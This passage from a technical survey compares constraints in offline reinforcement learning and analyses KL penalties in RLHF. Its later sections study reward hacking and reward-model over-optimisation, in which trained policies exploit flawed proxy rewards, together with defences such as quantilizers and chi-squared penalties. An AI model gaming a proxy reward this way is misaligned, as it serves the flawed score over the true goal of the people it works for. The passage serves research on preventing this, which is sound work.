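| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.91 |

A support constraint would give 1 in every column. The expectile comes close to 1 only if τ is well above 1 − p, so at ordinary settings IQL still depends on how common the good actions are. Raising τ also makes V more sensitive to errors, since a recorded action with one lucky outcome can determine the state's value. In *PIQL*, Han, Afifi and Marot (2026) ran IQL with τ at 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 on ten D4RL datasets and found that its performance varied considerably. Their method replaces the fixed τ with one that rises as the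 learned policy gets closer to the behaviour policy.

In a continuous problem, most states have only one recorded action, so IQL relies on the network to pool similar states in order to compare actions. It trains its policy by the same weighted imitation as AWR, which amounts to a KL penalty. The Q-values can therefore be calculated as if nearly the best recorded action will be taken, while the policy still favours common actions.

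The *in-sample softmax*, from a method called InAC, removes that preference. As Han and colleagues present it in their paper on constraint interpolation, InAC imitates each recorded action with weight

exp(A(s, a)/α) / β(a|s).

An action appears in the data in proportion to β(a|s), so dividing its weight by β cancels the effect of its frequency. The resulting policy is proportional to exp(A/α) over the recorded actions and zero elsewhere. Suppose a good action has β = 0.1 and value 1, while a common one has β = 0.9 and value 0. With α = 0.5, AWR's weights give the good action 45% of the probability, and InAC's give it 88%.

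But InAC has no threshold, so every recorded action counts equally, however rare. Suppose one-thousandth of the common action's probability moves to a third action, whose true value is also 0 but whose estimated value is 2 after a lucky outcome. AWR then chooses the third action 3% of the time, and InAC chooses it 87% of the time. An ε-support constraint with ε = 0.01 would exclude it.

Han and colleagues' algorithm, ACPO, moves between these extremes automatically. It uses the two-part penalty described earlier, which gives InAC's weights at λ = 0 and AWR's at λ = α. ACPO raises λ when the policy's average ln β falls below a limit and lowers λ when the average is above it. The developer chooses this limit instead of λ. Han and colleagues report gains on D4RL and the newer NeoRL2 collection.

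### Many small steps away from the behaviour policy

Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Supported Trust Region Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, reach a support constraint more gradually. Their method, STR, starts with a policy that copies a fitted model of β. It then repeatedly imitates the recorded actions, each with weight

(π(a|s)/β(a|s)) · exp(A(s, a)/λ),

where π is the current policy. The first factor makes the recorded actions stand in for samples from π, apart from any that lie outside the data. Each round therefore multiplies the policy's probabilities by exp(A/λ) and rescales them, whereas AWAC goes back to β every time.

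If the Q-values stayed fixed, STR's policy after k rounds would be proportional to β(a) · exp(kQ(a)/λ), which is the KL-penalised optimum with a penalty weight of λ/k. In the open state of the earlier two-state example, with λ = 1, STR would take the best action 23% of the time after one round, 69% after three and over 99.9% after ten, while AWAC would stay at 23%. In effect, STR weakens a KL penalty each round and recalculates the Q-values.

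With exact Q-values in a table, Mao and colleagues prove that every round improves the policy until it is the best one within the support. With approximate values, they prove only a limit on how much worse a round can make the policy. For their step-size setting α = 0.1 and discount factor γ = 0.99, an average value error of 1 raises that limit by 20, where returns can reach 100 if rewards lie between 0 and 1.

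The second proof also assumes a bound on the ratio between how often the learned policy and β visit each state and action. Mao and colleagues consider this very likely to hold because the two policies have the same support. But policies with the same support can still have very large ratios. For example, if β takes an action once in a million decisions and the learned policy always takes it, the density ratio for that action is a million.

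STR averaged 77.5 over 15 D4RL datasets for running and hopping robots, compared with 65.0 for AWAC. In AntMaze, the averages were 71.7 and 22.0. On data from random policies, where β is a poor policy to imitate, STR scored 20.6 against AWAC's 6.1 on HalfCheetah and 31.3 against 9.2 on Hopper. STR also did better at every penalty strength in a separate comparison, so retuning AWAC within that range would not have made it match STR. These results are among the better evidence for relaxing a distribution constraint, because the two methods have similar updates.

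Imitating recorded actions seems important. MPO, which imitates samples from its own policy, averaged only 14.3 on the same 15 datasets, although it had the highest scores on random data for HalfCheetah and Hopper. STR can still use actions outside the data, because its backup draws the next action from the learned policy, a normal distribution that gives every action some density. Overestimates can therefore still enter the targets.

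### Candidates from a generative model

EMaQ draws N actions from a model of β and takes the one with the highest estimated value. It is BCQ without the network that adjusts the candidates, so the earlier result applies exactly: no action becomes more than N times as likely as under the model. N replaces ε and, unlike a density threshold, doesn't depend on the units of the actions. However, EMaQ must score every candidate each time it chooses an action. In the SPOT paper's timings, SPOT chose actions more than twice as fast as BCQ with 100 candidates.

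LASER, described earlier, trains a policy to choose the noise that goes into the generative model, so it doesn't need many candidates or a density estimate. The permitted range of the noise takes the role of ε. PLAS, an older method in which a policy also chooses a generative model's input, averaged 27.4 in AntMaze, compared with 59.9 for SPOT.

All these methods inherit the errors of their generative model. *Flow Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Chae, Park and colleagues, 2026) compared several models on two-dimensional actions that formed four clusters. A normal distribution had its peak in the empty space between the clusters. A variational autoencoder found the clusters but also produced actions outside them. A diffusion model with 50 steps produced realistic actions, but the density estimate derived from it barely separated the clusters. That casts some doubt on OSC's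 estimates, although Gao and colleagues found that a diffusion model improved results on most of their datasets.

Chae and colleagues use a *flow model*, which learns a velocity at each point that carries random noise to a realistic action. Following the flow also gives the density, and in their test this was close to the true one. Their method, Flow Actor-Critic, then lowers the Q-values of the policy's actions with weight

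w(s, a) = max(0, 1 − β(a|s)/ε),

where β is the flow model's estimate. The weight is zero at or above the threshold and rises steadily to 1 as the density falls to zero. Where the true β is positive, one round of training in a table subtracts a multiple of w · π/β from the usual target. Unlike the penalties in SPOT and OSC, this one acts on the Q-function itself, so it can reduce an overestimate before a backup passes it on.

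Chae and colleagues propose two ways to set the density threshold ε from the data. The first uses the lowest estimated density of any recorded action, which suits data with many states but little variety of action. This keeps every recorded action, but a single outlier among a million records can push the threshold close to zero in every state. The second uses the densities of the recorded actions in the current training batch, so that the threshold adapts to how varied behaviour is in different states, whereas a fixed ε can be lenient in one state and impossible to meet in another.

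The policy still has a distribution constraint, which penalises the squared distance between its action and the flow model's action for the same noise. Chae and colleagues argue that this penalty can be weak because the Q-function already discourages unsupported actions. They report the best results so far on D4RL and on the difficult tasks in OGBench, a newer benchmark.

### Is support the least restrictive safe constraint?

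Mao and colleagues (2025) write that the support constraint is generally considered the least restrictive, because the quality of actions outside the support can't be assessed reliably. This is right if nothing is assumed about those actions. Fujimoto and colleagues' theorem on batch-constrained policies supports the same conclusion for deterministic problems.

However, values often change gradually with the action. If a robot pushed with a force of 0.50 and did well, a force of 0.51 is probably fine too, even if β never used it. If the value changes by at most L per unit of action, an action 0.05 away from one worth 10 is worth at least 10 − 0.05L. A rule that permits such actions can be safe even though it allows some outside the support.

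Mao and colleagues build a method on this idea, adaptive neighbourhood-constrained Q-learning (ANQ). It permits any action within a set distance of a recorded one:

1. One network proposes a small change to each recorded action that would raise its estimated value.
2. IQL's expectile then approximates the highest value among the changed actions.
3. The policy imitates the changed actions, with greater weight on those with a higher advantage.

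ANQ permits a distance of ε · exp(−αA(s, a)), where ε is also a distance, so it searches a larger neighbourhood around actions with lower advantage. With α = 1, the limit is 2.7ε for an advantage of −1 and 0.37ε for an advantage of 1. In practice, ANQ replaces this strict limit with a penalty on the size of the change. It doesn't need a model of β.

One of Mao and colleagues' theoretical results concerns how fast the Q-network's output can change between neighbouring actions. It applies to an idealised kind of very wide network and does not cover the true values, which can change sharply. For example, if a car passes a wall with five centimetres to spare, steering ten centimetres closer causes a crash, but a smooth network may rate the two actions almost equally.

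Another result does assume that the environment responds smoothly to actions. It bounds the difference between the states visited under ANQ's constraint and those visited under some policy that uses only recorded actions. The bound is γKε/(2(1 − γ)), where K measures how fast the next-state probabilities change with the action. With γ = 0.99 and K = 1, the bound exceeds 1, the largest possible difference, once ε is above about 0.02.

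Mao and colleagues also prove that the neighbourhoods approximate the support if the data contains enough actions from the same state. For six-component actions, the theorem requires at least 64 times as many records to halve the radius, but robot data usually has only one record per state. The neighbourhoods can then exclude supported actions far from that record and include unsupported ones near it.

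In experiments, a moderate neighbourhood did better than none or a very large one, and the very large one made the values diverge in some runs. When Mao and colleagues mixed expert data with random data, ANQ generally beat CQL, IQL and SPOT, by a wider margin when there was less expert data. It had a similar advantage over IQL and SPOT when they removed parts of the AntMaze data. Smoothness therefore seems a reasonable assumption for these simulated robots. The tests don't show how well ANQ would work where a small change in an action can abruptly change its effect.

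### Better constraints or better models

The table shows average D4RL scores, calculated from the results in the papers above, for nine datasets of running and hopping robots and for six AntMaze datasets.

| Method | How it limits actions | Running and hopping | AntMaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3+BC | Squared distance from recorded actions | 75.3 | 20.0 |
| IQL | Recorded actions in the backup | 76.9 | 65.4 |
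| SPOT | Penalty on low density | 85.9 | 59.9 |
| OSC | Penalty below a density threshold | 90.9 | 62.4 |
| STR | Reweighted recorded actions | 87.7 | 71.7 |
| ANQ | Neighbourhoods of recorded actions | 89.8 | 73.6 |

The methods with looser constraints score higher on the robot tasks, but small differences mean little. AWAC averages 50.1 on the same nine datasets in the SPOT paper and 73.2 in the STR paper, a larger gap than any between methods in the table's robot column. A distribution constraint can also do very well in the mazes, where Tarasov and colleagues' ReBRAC averaged 76.8, more than any method in the table, though it used its own networks and discount factors.

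SPOT's results depend heavily on its density model and underlying algorithm. Replacing the density model with a normal distribution lowered its AntMaze average from 59.9 to 49.3. Replacing TD3 with SAC lowered the average to 32.9, or to 25.8 without SAC's entropy term, even though the penalty on low density stayed the same. SPOT's developers suggest that TD3 does better because it adds noise to the actions in its targets, which limits the spread of errors. STR, by contrast, did about equally well with a normal distribution and a variational autoencoder on most datasets, perhaps because it uses the density only to weight recorded actions.

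More expressive policies make the source of a gain harder to identify. A policy with a single peak can't represent two clusters of good actions, whatever the constraint. Flow Actor-Critic combines a more flexible policy with a new penalty on the Q-function, so its lead over older methods could come from either. The fairest measure of the penalty's effect is Flow Actor-Critic's lead over the earlier flow method whose policy it uses, since that method trains an ordinary Q-function without the penalty.

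## Limits on the density ratio, between support and KL

A support constraint treats all actions above its threshold alike, even if one appears in the data four times and another four thousand times. KL takes these frequencies into account, but so weakly that it admitted policy B in the eleven-action example. Limits on the density ratio π(a)/β(a) lie between the two. They cap the learned policy's probability of taking an action at a multiple of the behaviour policy's, so an action that was very rare in the data has to stay rare.

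### Four records against four thousand

Suppose the data for one state covers 101 actions. One action is worth 1 and appears 4,000 times. The other 100 are worth 0 and appear four times each. Every recorded reward includes noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the learner estimates each action's value by averaging its recorded rewards.

The typical error of that average is 0.016 for the common action and 0.5 for a rare one. Each rare action's estimate is right on average, but the highest of the 100 estimates has a mean of about 1.25, and there is a 90% chance that at least one exceeds 1. A policy that may take any recorded action will therefore usually choose a worthless one, and the policy's expected true value is about 0.10.

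Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, analyse the same kind of problem and call the effect *spurious correlation*. The choice of action and the errors in the estimates come from the same data, so the learner tends to choose an action with few records whose rewards were high by chance, and more records of the good action would not prevent this.

A threshold of ε = 0.01 would exclude the rare actions here, because each makes up only 0.09% of the data. But the error of an estimate depends on the number of records, and β is only a proportion. An action with β = 0.01 has about four records in a state that appears 400 times in the data, and about 4,000 in a state that appears 400,000 times.

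### Pessimism and coverage

Pessimism deals with the number of records directly. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, study a rule that chooses the action with the highest *lower confidence bound*, which is its estimated value minus a penalty b(a). For rewards between 0 and 1, they use

b(a) = √(ln(2|A|/δ) / (2N(a))),

where |A| is the number of actions, N(a) is the number of records of action a, and δ is a small probability of error that the developer accepts.

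In the example with 101 actions, a simpler penalty of 3/√N(a) is enough. It subtracts 1.5 from each rare action's estimate and 0.05 from the common action's, which reduces the chance of choosing a worthless action from 90% to about one in 20,000.

The rule has a short justification. Suppose that no estimate is wrong by more than its penalty. If the rule chooses action â and the best action is a*, then

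value of â ≥ estimate of â − b(â) ≥ estimate of a* − b(a*) ≥ value of a* − 2b(a*).

The first and last steps hold because each penalty is at least as large as the error in its estimate, and the middle step holds because â has the highest penalised estimate. The loss is therefore at most 2b(a*). This bound depends on how often the data contains the best action, and poor data on the other actions does not loosen it.

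Theorists describe this requirement in terms of *coverage*. Let d(s, a) be the share of time that a policy π spends taking action a in state s, with later steps weighted less, and let μ(s, a) be the share of the data with that state and action. The coverage coefficient of π is the largest value of d(s, a)/μ(s, a), so a low coefficient means good coverage. In the example, it is 1.1 for a policy that always takes the good action and 1,100 for one that always takes a particular rare action.

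*Single-policy coverage* requires a low coefficient only for the policy that the learner hopes to match. Older theory usually required it for every policy, which would mean 1,100 here. Kumar and colleagues' bound for BEAR lies between these requirements, since it depends on all the policies that the constraint allows. With a lower confidence bound, Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that the loss in a single-state problem is at most about

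2√(C* ln(2|A|/δ) / N),

where C* is the best policy's coefficient and N is the total number of records. Without pessimism, good coverage of the best action isn't enough. They show that for any dataset size from 500 upwards there is a problem in which the best action makes up over 90% of the data, yet choosing the highest average loses almost 0.3 in expectation.

Jin and colleagues extend the argument to sequences of decisions by subtracting a penalty in every backup. If the penalties are at least as large as the errors, the loss is at most twice the total penalty that the best policy would incur along its path. This bound does not require the learned policy to stay close to β.

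This guarantee depends on the penalties covering the errors. Jin and colleagues construct such penalties for problems in which rewards and transitions are linear in known features, but there is no equally dependable construction for neural networks. In Fujimoto and colleagues' experiment, for example, several Q-networks could give similar estimates for actions absent from their training data. A limit on the density ratio is a cruder substitute that needs only an estimate of β.

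Pessimism is not always the best use of the data. In a single-state problem where the best action makes up more than half the records, choosing the most common action works well. With a coefficient of 1.1, 20 records bring the expected loss below 0.00002. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that no setting of δ makes their pessimistic rule optimal both on such data and on more varied data. In single-decision problems with two or more states, however, the rule is close to optimal at every level of coverage.

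### Chi-squared divergence and the maximum ratio

The simplest limit applies to the *maximum density ratio*, which is the largest value of π(a)/β(a) over all actions. The *chi-squared divergence* uses the average ratio instead:

χ²(π‖β) = Σ π(a) · π(a)/β(a) − 1.

The χ²-divergence is the f-divergence with f(x) = (x − 1)², and it is zero when the policies are equal. In the eleven-action example, both measures rank the two policies in the same order as the support threshold does, while KL ranks them in the opposite order.

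| Policy | KL, in nats | Chi-squared | Maximum ratio | ε-support with ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: best common action only | 2.30 | 9 | 10 | Admitted |
| B: 5% on the rare action | 0.49 | 2,500 | 50,000 | Rejected |

This is because KL averages the logarithm of the ratio. Policy B takes the rare action 50,000 times as often as β does, but the logarithm of 50,000 is only 10.8. Chi-squared averages the ratio itself, and 5% of 50,000 is 2,500.

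Suppose we set each limit just high enough to admit policy A. A policy can then put about 20% of its probability on the rare action under the KL limit, 0.3% under the chi-squared limit, and 0.001% under the maximum-ratio limit. If the action were a million times rarer, the KL limit would allow about 9.5% and the chi-squared limit only 0.0003%.

For a policy that always takes the same action, all three measures depend only on that action's probability under β. A maximum ratio of M then has the same effect as a support threshold of 1/M. The measures lead to different conclusions only for policies that divide their probability among several actions, as policy B does.

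Chi-squared also limits how much harm an estimation error can do. Let e(a) be the error in the estimated value of action a. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a standard result about averages of products,

average of e under π ≤ √((1 + χ²) · average of e² under β).

If the Q-function overrates the rare action by 100 and is otherwise correct, the average squared error under β is only 0.01, so a check against the data would probably miss the error. By the inequality, policy A's value is overestimated by at most 0.32. For policy B the bound is 5.0, which equals the overestimate found earlier.

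A chi-squared penalty is also easier to tune than a KL penalty in this example. The policy that maximises the estimated value minus α · χ² is

π*(a) = β(a) · max(0, Q(a) − ν)/(2α),

where the constant ν makes the probabilities add up to 1. The density ratio rises in proportion to Q above ν, whereas under a KL penalty it rises exponentially. Take the earlier case in which the best common action is worth 1 and the Q-function wrongly rates the rare action at 5. Any α between 0.0002 and 0.05 makes the policy choose the best common action at least 99% of the time. With a KL penalty, no α achieves more than about 51%.

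These limits still have some of the faults of a distribution constraint. With a maximum ratio of 10, a policy can take an action with β = 0.02 at most 20% of the time, however good the action is. A support threshold of 0.01 would let the policy take it every time. If β is uniform over 1,000 actions, the same maximum ratio means the policy must spread its probability over at least 100 of them.

### Copying the behaviour policy where records are scarce

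Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, apply a limit only where the data is thin. Their method, SPIBB, assumes that the developer knows β, as a company would if it wanted to improve a system it already runs. In each state, the method works as follows:

1. It gives every action with fewer than a minimum number of records the same probability as β does.
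2. It gives all the remaining probability to the highest-rated of the other actions.

The Bellman backup uses the same rule for the next action. If no action in a state has enough records, SPIBB copies β there, whereas a support constraint with the same minimum number of records would leave the policy with no allowed action.

With a minimum of ten records, SPIBB matches β in the 101-action example, taking the good action 90.9% of the time and the rare ones 9.1% of the time. This is safe but doesn't improve on β. A looser variant lets the policy take rarely recorded actions less often than β does, but never more often, which amounts to a maximum ratio of 1 for those actions and no limit for the rest. In the example, it drops all the rare actions except the few with estimates above 1, which raises the expected value from 0.91 to 0.998.

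The stricter version has a high-probability bound on how much worse the learned policy can be than β. The bound shrinks as the minimum number of records rises, but it is very loose. For the 25-state grid in Laroche and colleagues' experiments, with a minimum of 20 records, γ = 0.95 and 95% confidence, it allows a loss of over 100, although no return there can exceed 1.

The experiments are more encouraging. Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 datasets for the grid and measured the average performance of the resulting policies and the performance of the worst 1%. Ordinary reinforcement learning outperformed β on average but quite often produced disastrous policies, even from large datasets, because β took some actions so rarely that the data contained them only once or twice. The looser variant outperformed β even in the worst 1% of cases.

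On randomly generated problems with a poor β, SPIBB was too cautious when data was scarce, and ordinary reinforcement learning did better. With a very good β, only the two SPIBB variants were safe. The looser variant usually did better than the strict one despite having no guarantee. It lost this advantage when the data came from a uniformly random policy, probably because a low count was then no longer evidence that an action was bad.

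Counting is harder when states never recur exactly. For a simulated helicopter, Laroche and colleagues counted nearby states as partial matches and combined SPIBB with DQN. Plain DQN did much worse than β. SPIBB did better than β on average with a minimum of one record, and better than β in the worst 10% of runs with a minimum of eight. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) reports that a softer version of the method improved safety and average performance in its tests.

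### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed a related rule, the *quantilizer*, for a different danger, which is that the estimates may be wrong because the developer left something important out of the objective. More data would not correct that. Taylor worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of a system told to make money on the stock market, with no regard for whether it causes a crash.

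A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, such as the actions a person might take, which corresponds to β. It ranks the actions by estimated value, keeps the top fraction q of the base distribution's probability, and samples from that part. With q = 0.1, it picks at random from the best-rated tenth of what the person might do. No action can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution.

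This limit leads directly to a bound on harm. Let h(a) be the harm from action a that the objective leaves out, and suppose it is never negative. Then

Σ π(a)h(a) = Σ β(a) · (π(a)/β(a)) · h(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ β(a)h(a).

A quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, even if nobody knows which actions are harmful. If the base distribution is a person's actions, which cause an expected harm of 0.001 per decision, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 causes an expected harm of at most 0.1 per decision.

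Taylor also proved that no other rule with the same guarantee achieves a higher estimated value. If a policy made some action more than 1/q times as likely as before, all the harm might lie in that action, and the bound would fail. Any rule with this guarantee must therefore keep this ratio at or below 1/q for every action. A policy maximises the estimated value within that limit by giving the best-rated action as much probability as the limit allows, then the next best, and so on, which is what a quantilizer does.

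With q = 0.1, a quantilizer takes the best common action 99.999% of the time in the eleven-action example, even if the rare action is overrated. BCQ with ten candidates satisfies the same limit on the density ratio but takes the best common action only about 65% of the time. In the 101-action example, the quantilizer's expected value is 0.98. A single setting also works for both states in the earlier two-state example. The quantilizer takes the best action every time in the open state and the unseen action at most 1% of the time in the narrow one.

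The bound is useful only if 1/q times the base distribution's expected harm is acceptable. A person who causes a disaster once in a million decisions may be safe enough for q = 0.1 but not for q = 0.0001. The bound also assumes that h is never negative. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows that the guarantee weakens if some actions have hidden benefits, because these can cancel the hidden harms in the average. Suppose half the base distribution has a hidden benefit of 10 and the other half a hidden harm of 10. The average harm is zero, but a quantilizer with q = 0.5 might choose only harmful actions. If hidden benefits have no upper limit, only exact imitation has a guarantee.

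Repeated decisions are also a problem because the ratios multiply, as they did over policy A's ten decisions. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions, but it assumes that the costs are independent.

Carey tested quantilizers in three video-game and simulation tasks with deliberately flawed rewards. In Hopper, for example, the reward encouraged leaning forward, which taught an ordinary learner to fall over. He approximated each quantilizer by imitating the highest-scoring human demonstrations. The quantilizers beat the ordinary learners in all three tasks, but they clearly beat plain imitation only in Hopper, with q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. The guarantee applied only in one of those two, a pinball game. That game had just 380 demonstrations, so small values of q left very few to imitate.

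### Chi-squared penalties against reward hacking

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use chi-squared for the same problem of a flawed objective. They call the reward used in training the *proxy* and assume that it has a correlation of r with the true reward on the behaviour of a base policy. *Reward hacking* occurs when a policy trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. Their theorem limits the damage:

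true gain ≥ (1/r) · [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)].

Each gain is the improvement in a reward over the base policy, measured in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. The proof is similar to that of the error bound above. We put both rewards on this scale and subtract r times the true reward from the proxy, which leaves a remainder with variance 1 − r² under the base policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a new policy can raise the mean of this remainder by at most √((1 − r²) · χ²).

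With r = 0.9, the subtracted term is 1.3 for policy A and about 22 for policy B. If the proxy assigns 1 to the best common action and 0 to the other common actions, policy A's proxy gain is 3, which guarantees a true gain of at least 1.9. Policy B would need a proxy gain of more than 22 for the bound to guarantee any true gain. A developer can't calculate the bound exactly because r depends on the unknown true reward.

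For sequences of decisions, the theorem compares *occupancy*, the share of time a policy spends taking each action in each state, rather than action probabilities. Laidlaw and colleagues illustrate the difference with a simulated insulin pump. A policy that gave slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step had similar action probabilities, but it pushed the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. They prove that, in general, almost no form of penalty on action probabilities alone can guarantee an improvement.

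They compared the penalties in five tasks. In the language model task, they used a large reward model in place of the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. The table shows the median true reward over five training runs, where higher is better. The traffic and glucose values are in thousands.

| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL, actions | Chi-squared, actions | KL, occupancy | Chi-squared, occupancy |
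|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Small grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Same as actions | Same as actions |

Every penalty prevented the collapse that followed training on the proxy alone. For glucose control, whether the penalty applied to actions or to occupancy mattered far more than which divergence it used. Chi-squared had a large advantage only in the small grid. In the pandemic task, a KL penalty on the states visited, ignoring the actions, gave the best result, scoring −10.24 against −10.68 for chi-squared.

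For the language model, a whole response counts as one action, so occupancy and action probabilities are equivalent. Chi-squared's lead of 0.13 there is smaller than the standard deviation between KL runs, which was 0.27. These scores also use the best strength for each penalty, which Laidlaw and colleagues found by measuring the true reward. They also found that chi-squared tended to work over a wider range of strengths, as it does in the eleven-action example. That might be more useful to a developer who can't measure the true reward. Chi-squared preference optimisation, discussed later, applies the same divergence to training directly on human comparisons.

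## What the KL penalty does in training on a learned reward

Most training on human preferences uses a distribution constraint, a KL penalty that keeps the language model close to the reference model. The penalty preserves fluent and varied writing well, but it protects less reliably against errors in the learned reward, because that protection depends on where the reward model's data came from and how large its errors can be.

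### From comparisons to a policy

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, developers fit a reward model to these comparisons, and an algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation) trains the language model to produce high-scoring responses. The reward model gives response y to prompt x the score r(x, y).

Reward models usually follow the Bradley–Terry formula, in which people prefer y₁ to y₂ with probability 1/(1 + exp(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁))). A response whose reward is one point higher has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one whose reward is three points higher has a 95% chance.

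The third step maximises

J(π) = average of r(x, y) − α · KL(π‖π_ref),

where π writes the responses, π_ref is the reference model and α is the penalty weight. (Papers on language models usually call this weight β.) In practice, as Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, write it, each response earns

r(x, y) − α · ln(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)).

The logarithm is easy to compute because it is a sum over tokens, the word fragments that a language model produces one at a time. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, which applies the score at the end of the response and a share of the penalty at each token. At an average of 0.05 nats per token, the shares in a 200-token response add up to 10 nats.

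### The reference model and the compared responses

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the usual statistical justification for the KL penalty, that it keeps the policy near the reward model's training data. But the penalty measures distance from the reference model, while the reward model was trained on the responses that people compared. The justification holds only if the reference model's distribution overlaps with those responses.

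In Wolf and colleagues' first round of training, the reference model's distribution coincides with the distribution of responses used to train the reward model, because the reference model wrote those responses. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead started from a fine-tuned Qwen model and fitted the reward model to hh-rlhf, an older public collection of comparisons between other models' responses.

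Suppose the reference model answers 5% of prompts with a table, but only one in 100,000 of the responses compared to train the reward model contained one. The reward model's scores for tables are then unreliable. If they are too high, training can raise the share of tables from 5% to 30% while adding only 0.32 nats of KL divergence. If the reference model had produced tables as rarely as they appeared in the comparisons, reaching 30% would have added 2.8 nats. The penalty is needlessly strict in the opposite case, where the reward model can score a style accurately but the reference model seldom uses it.

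Overlap doesn't stop training from exploiting the reward model's errors. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that a reward model can be accurate on average over the observed comparisons and still fail once training concentrates on the responses it overrates. In the eleven-action example, policy B concentrated on overrated responses while staying within 0.49 nats of the reference policy.

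### Fluency, diversity and the Bayesian reading

The KL penalty would still be useful if the reward were perfect. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) observe in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that, without the penalty, the best policy gives all its probability to the single highest-scoring response. A model asked for a short story would always write the same one. They call this *distribution collapse*, and they cite milder cases in translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation, where the text became less fluent and more repetitive. The penalty's entropy term is an advantage here, though it is a drawback for a robot that should always take the best action.

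Korbak and colleagues also interpret the KL-penalised optimum as a Bayesian posterior, with the reference model as the prior and exp(r/α) as the weight of the evidence. Suppose response A is 20 times as likely as response B under the reference model, but B's reward is three points higher. With α = 1, the evidence multiplies B's odds against A by e³, or about 20, so the two become about equally likely. With α = 0.5, the factor is about 400, and B becomes about 20 times as likely as A.

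On this reading, training is a search for the policy with the smallest KL divergence from the posterior. It can fail because the posterior is the wrong target or because the policy does not reach it. This reading also covers methods without reinforcement learning, such as generating responses and discarding the unacceptable ones. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the same equivalence for the whole sequence of states an agent passes through.

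Korbak and colleagues go further and credit RLHF's success to the divergence rather than to reward maximisation. They argue that reinforcement learning degenerates without the KL term, whereas a method that is not equivalent to reinforcement learning, and minimises the divergence in the other direction, gets comparable results. This is a good argument for using the penalty to preserve the model's language, but it gives no reason to trust the reward, since a wrong score enters the formula as evidence in the same way as a right one. Korbak and colleagues also acknowledge that the Bayesian reading helps little in choosing settings such as α.

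### Learned reward against true reward

Measuring reward over-optimisation with people is expensive because every stage of training needs many new judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore replaced people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained "proxy" reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of those pairs. Finally, they optimised language models from the GPT-3 series against a proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

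They used two kinds of optimisation. One was reinforcement learning with PPO. The other was *best-of-n* sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In both cases the proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL from the starting model, the gold scores closely followed these curves:

- best-of-n: d · (a − b · d)
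- reinforcement learning: d · (a − b · ln d)

The gold score starts at 0, and a and b are constants fitted separately for each method. Under these formulas, best-of-n has lost its whole gain when the KL reaches 4 times its value at the peak, and reinforcement learning when it reaches about 7.4 times. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. It then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

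Larger proxy reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance. Reinforcement learning used much more KL than best-of-n for the same amount of optimisation, so a KL budget that is safe for one method may be far too strict or too loose for another.

When Gao and colleagues varied the weight of the KL penalty, the gold score depended only on the KL the policy had reached. A heavier penalty made training settle at an earlier point on the same curve of gold score against KL, as stopping early would also have done. At a given KL, the penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score. They left the penalty out of their other experiments, although PPO has its own limit on how far each update can move the policy. They warn that the result may be sensitive to the training settings.

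Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to responses unlike those in the reward model's data. For example, a proxy may learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, and keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Over-optimisation occurred even though the responses in the comparison data came from the starting policy, so that the data overlapped with the reference model. Random noise in the proxy can't explain the fall. If true scores and errors are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, half of any gain in the proxy is real, and the gold score keeps rising with the proxy.

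These experiments used models from 2022, and a gold model can't reproduce the mistakes that people make when they compare responses. The pattern has since appeared with other kinds of reward. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained models on rubrics (lists of criteria for grading a response). On medical questions unlike those used in training, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning also fits direct preference optimisation and similar methods.

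### Heavy-tailed errors

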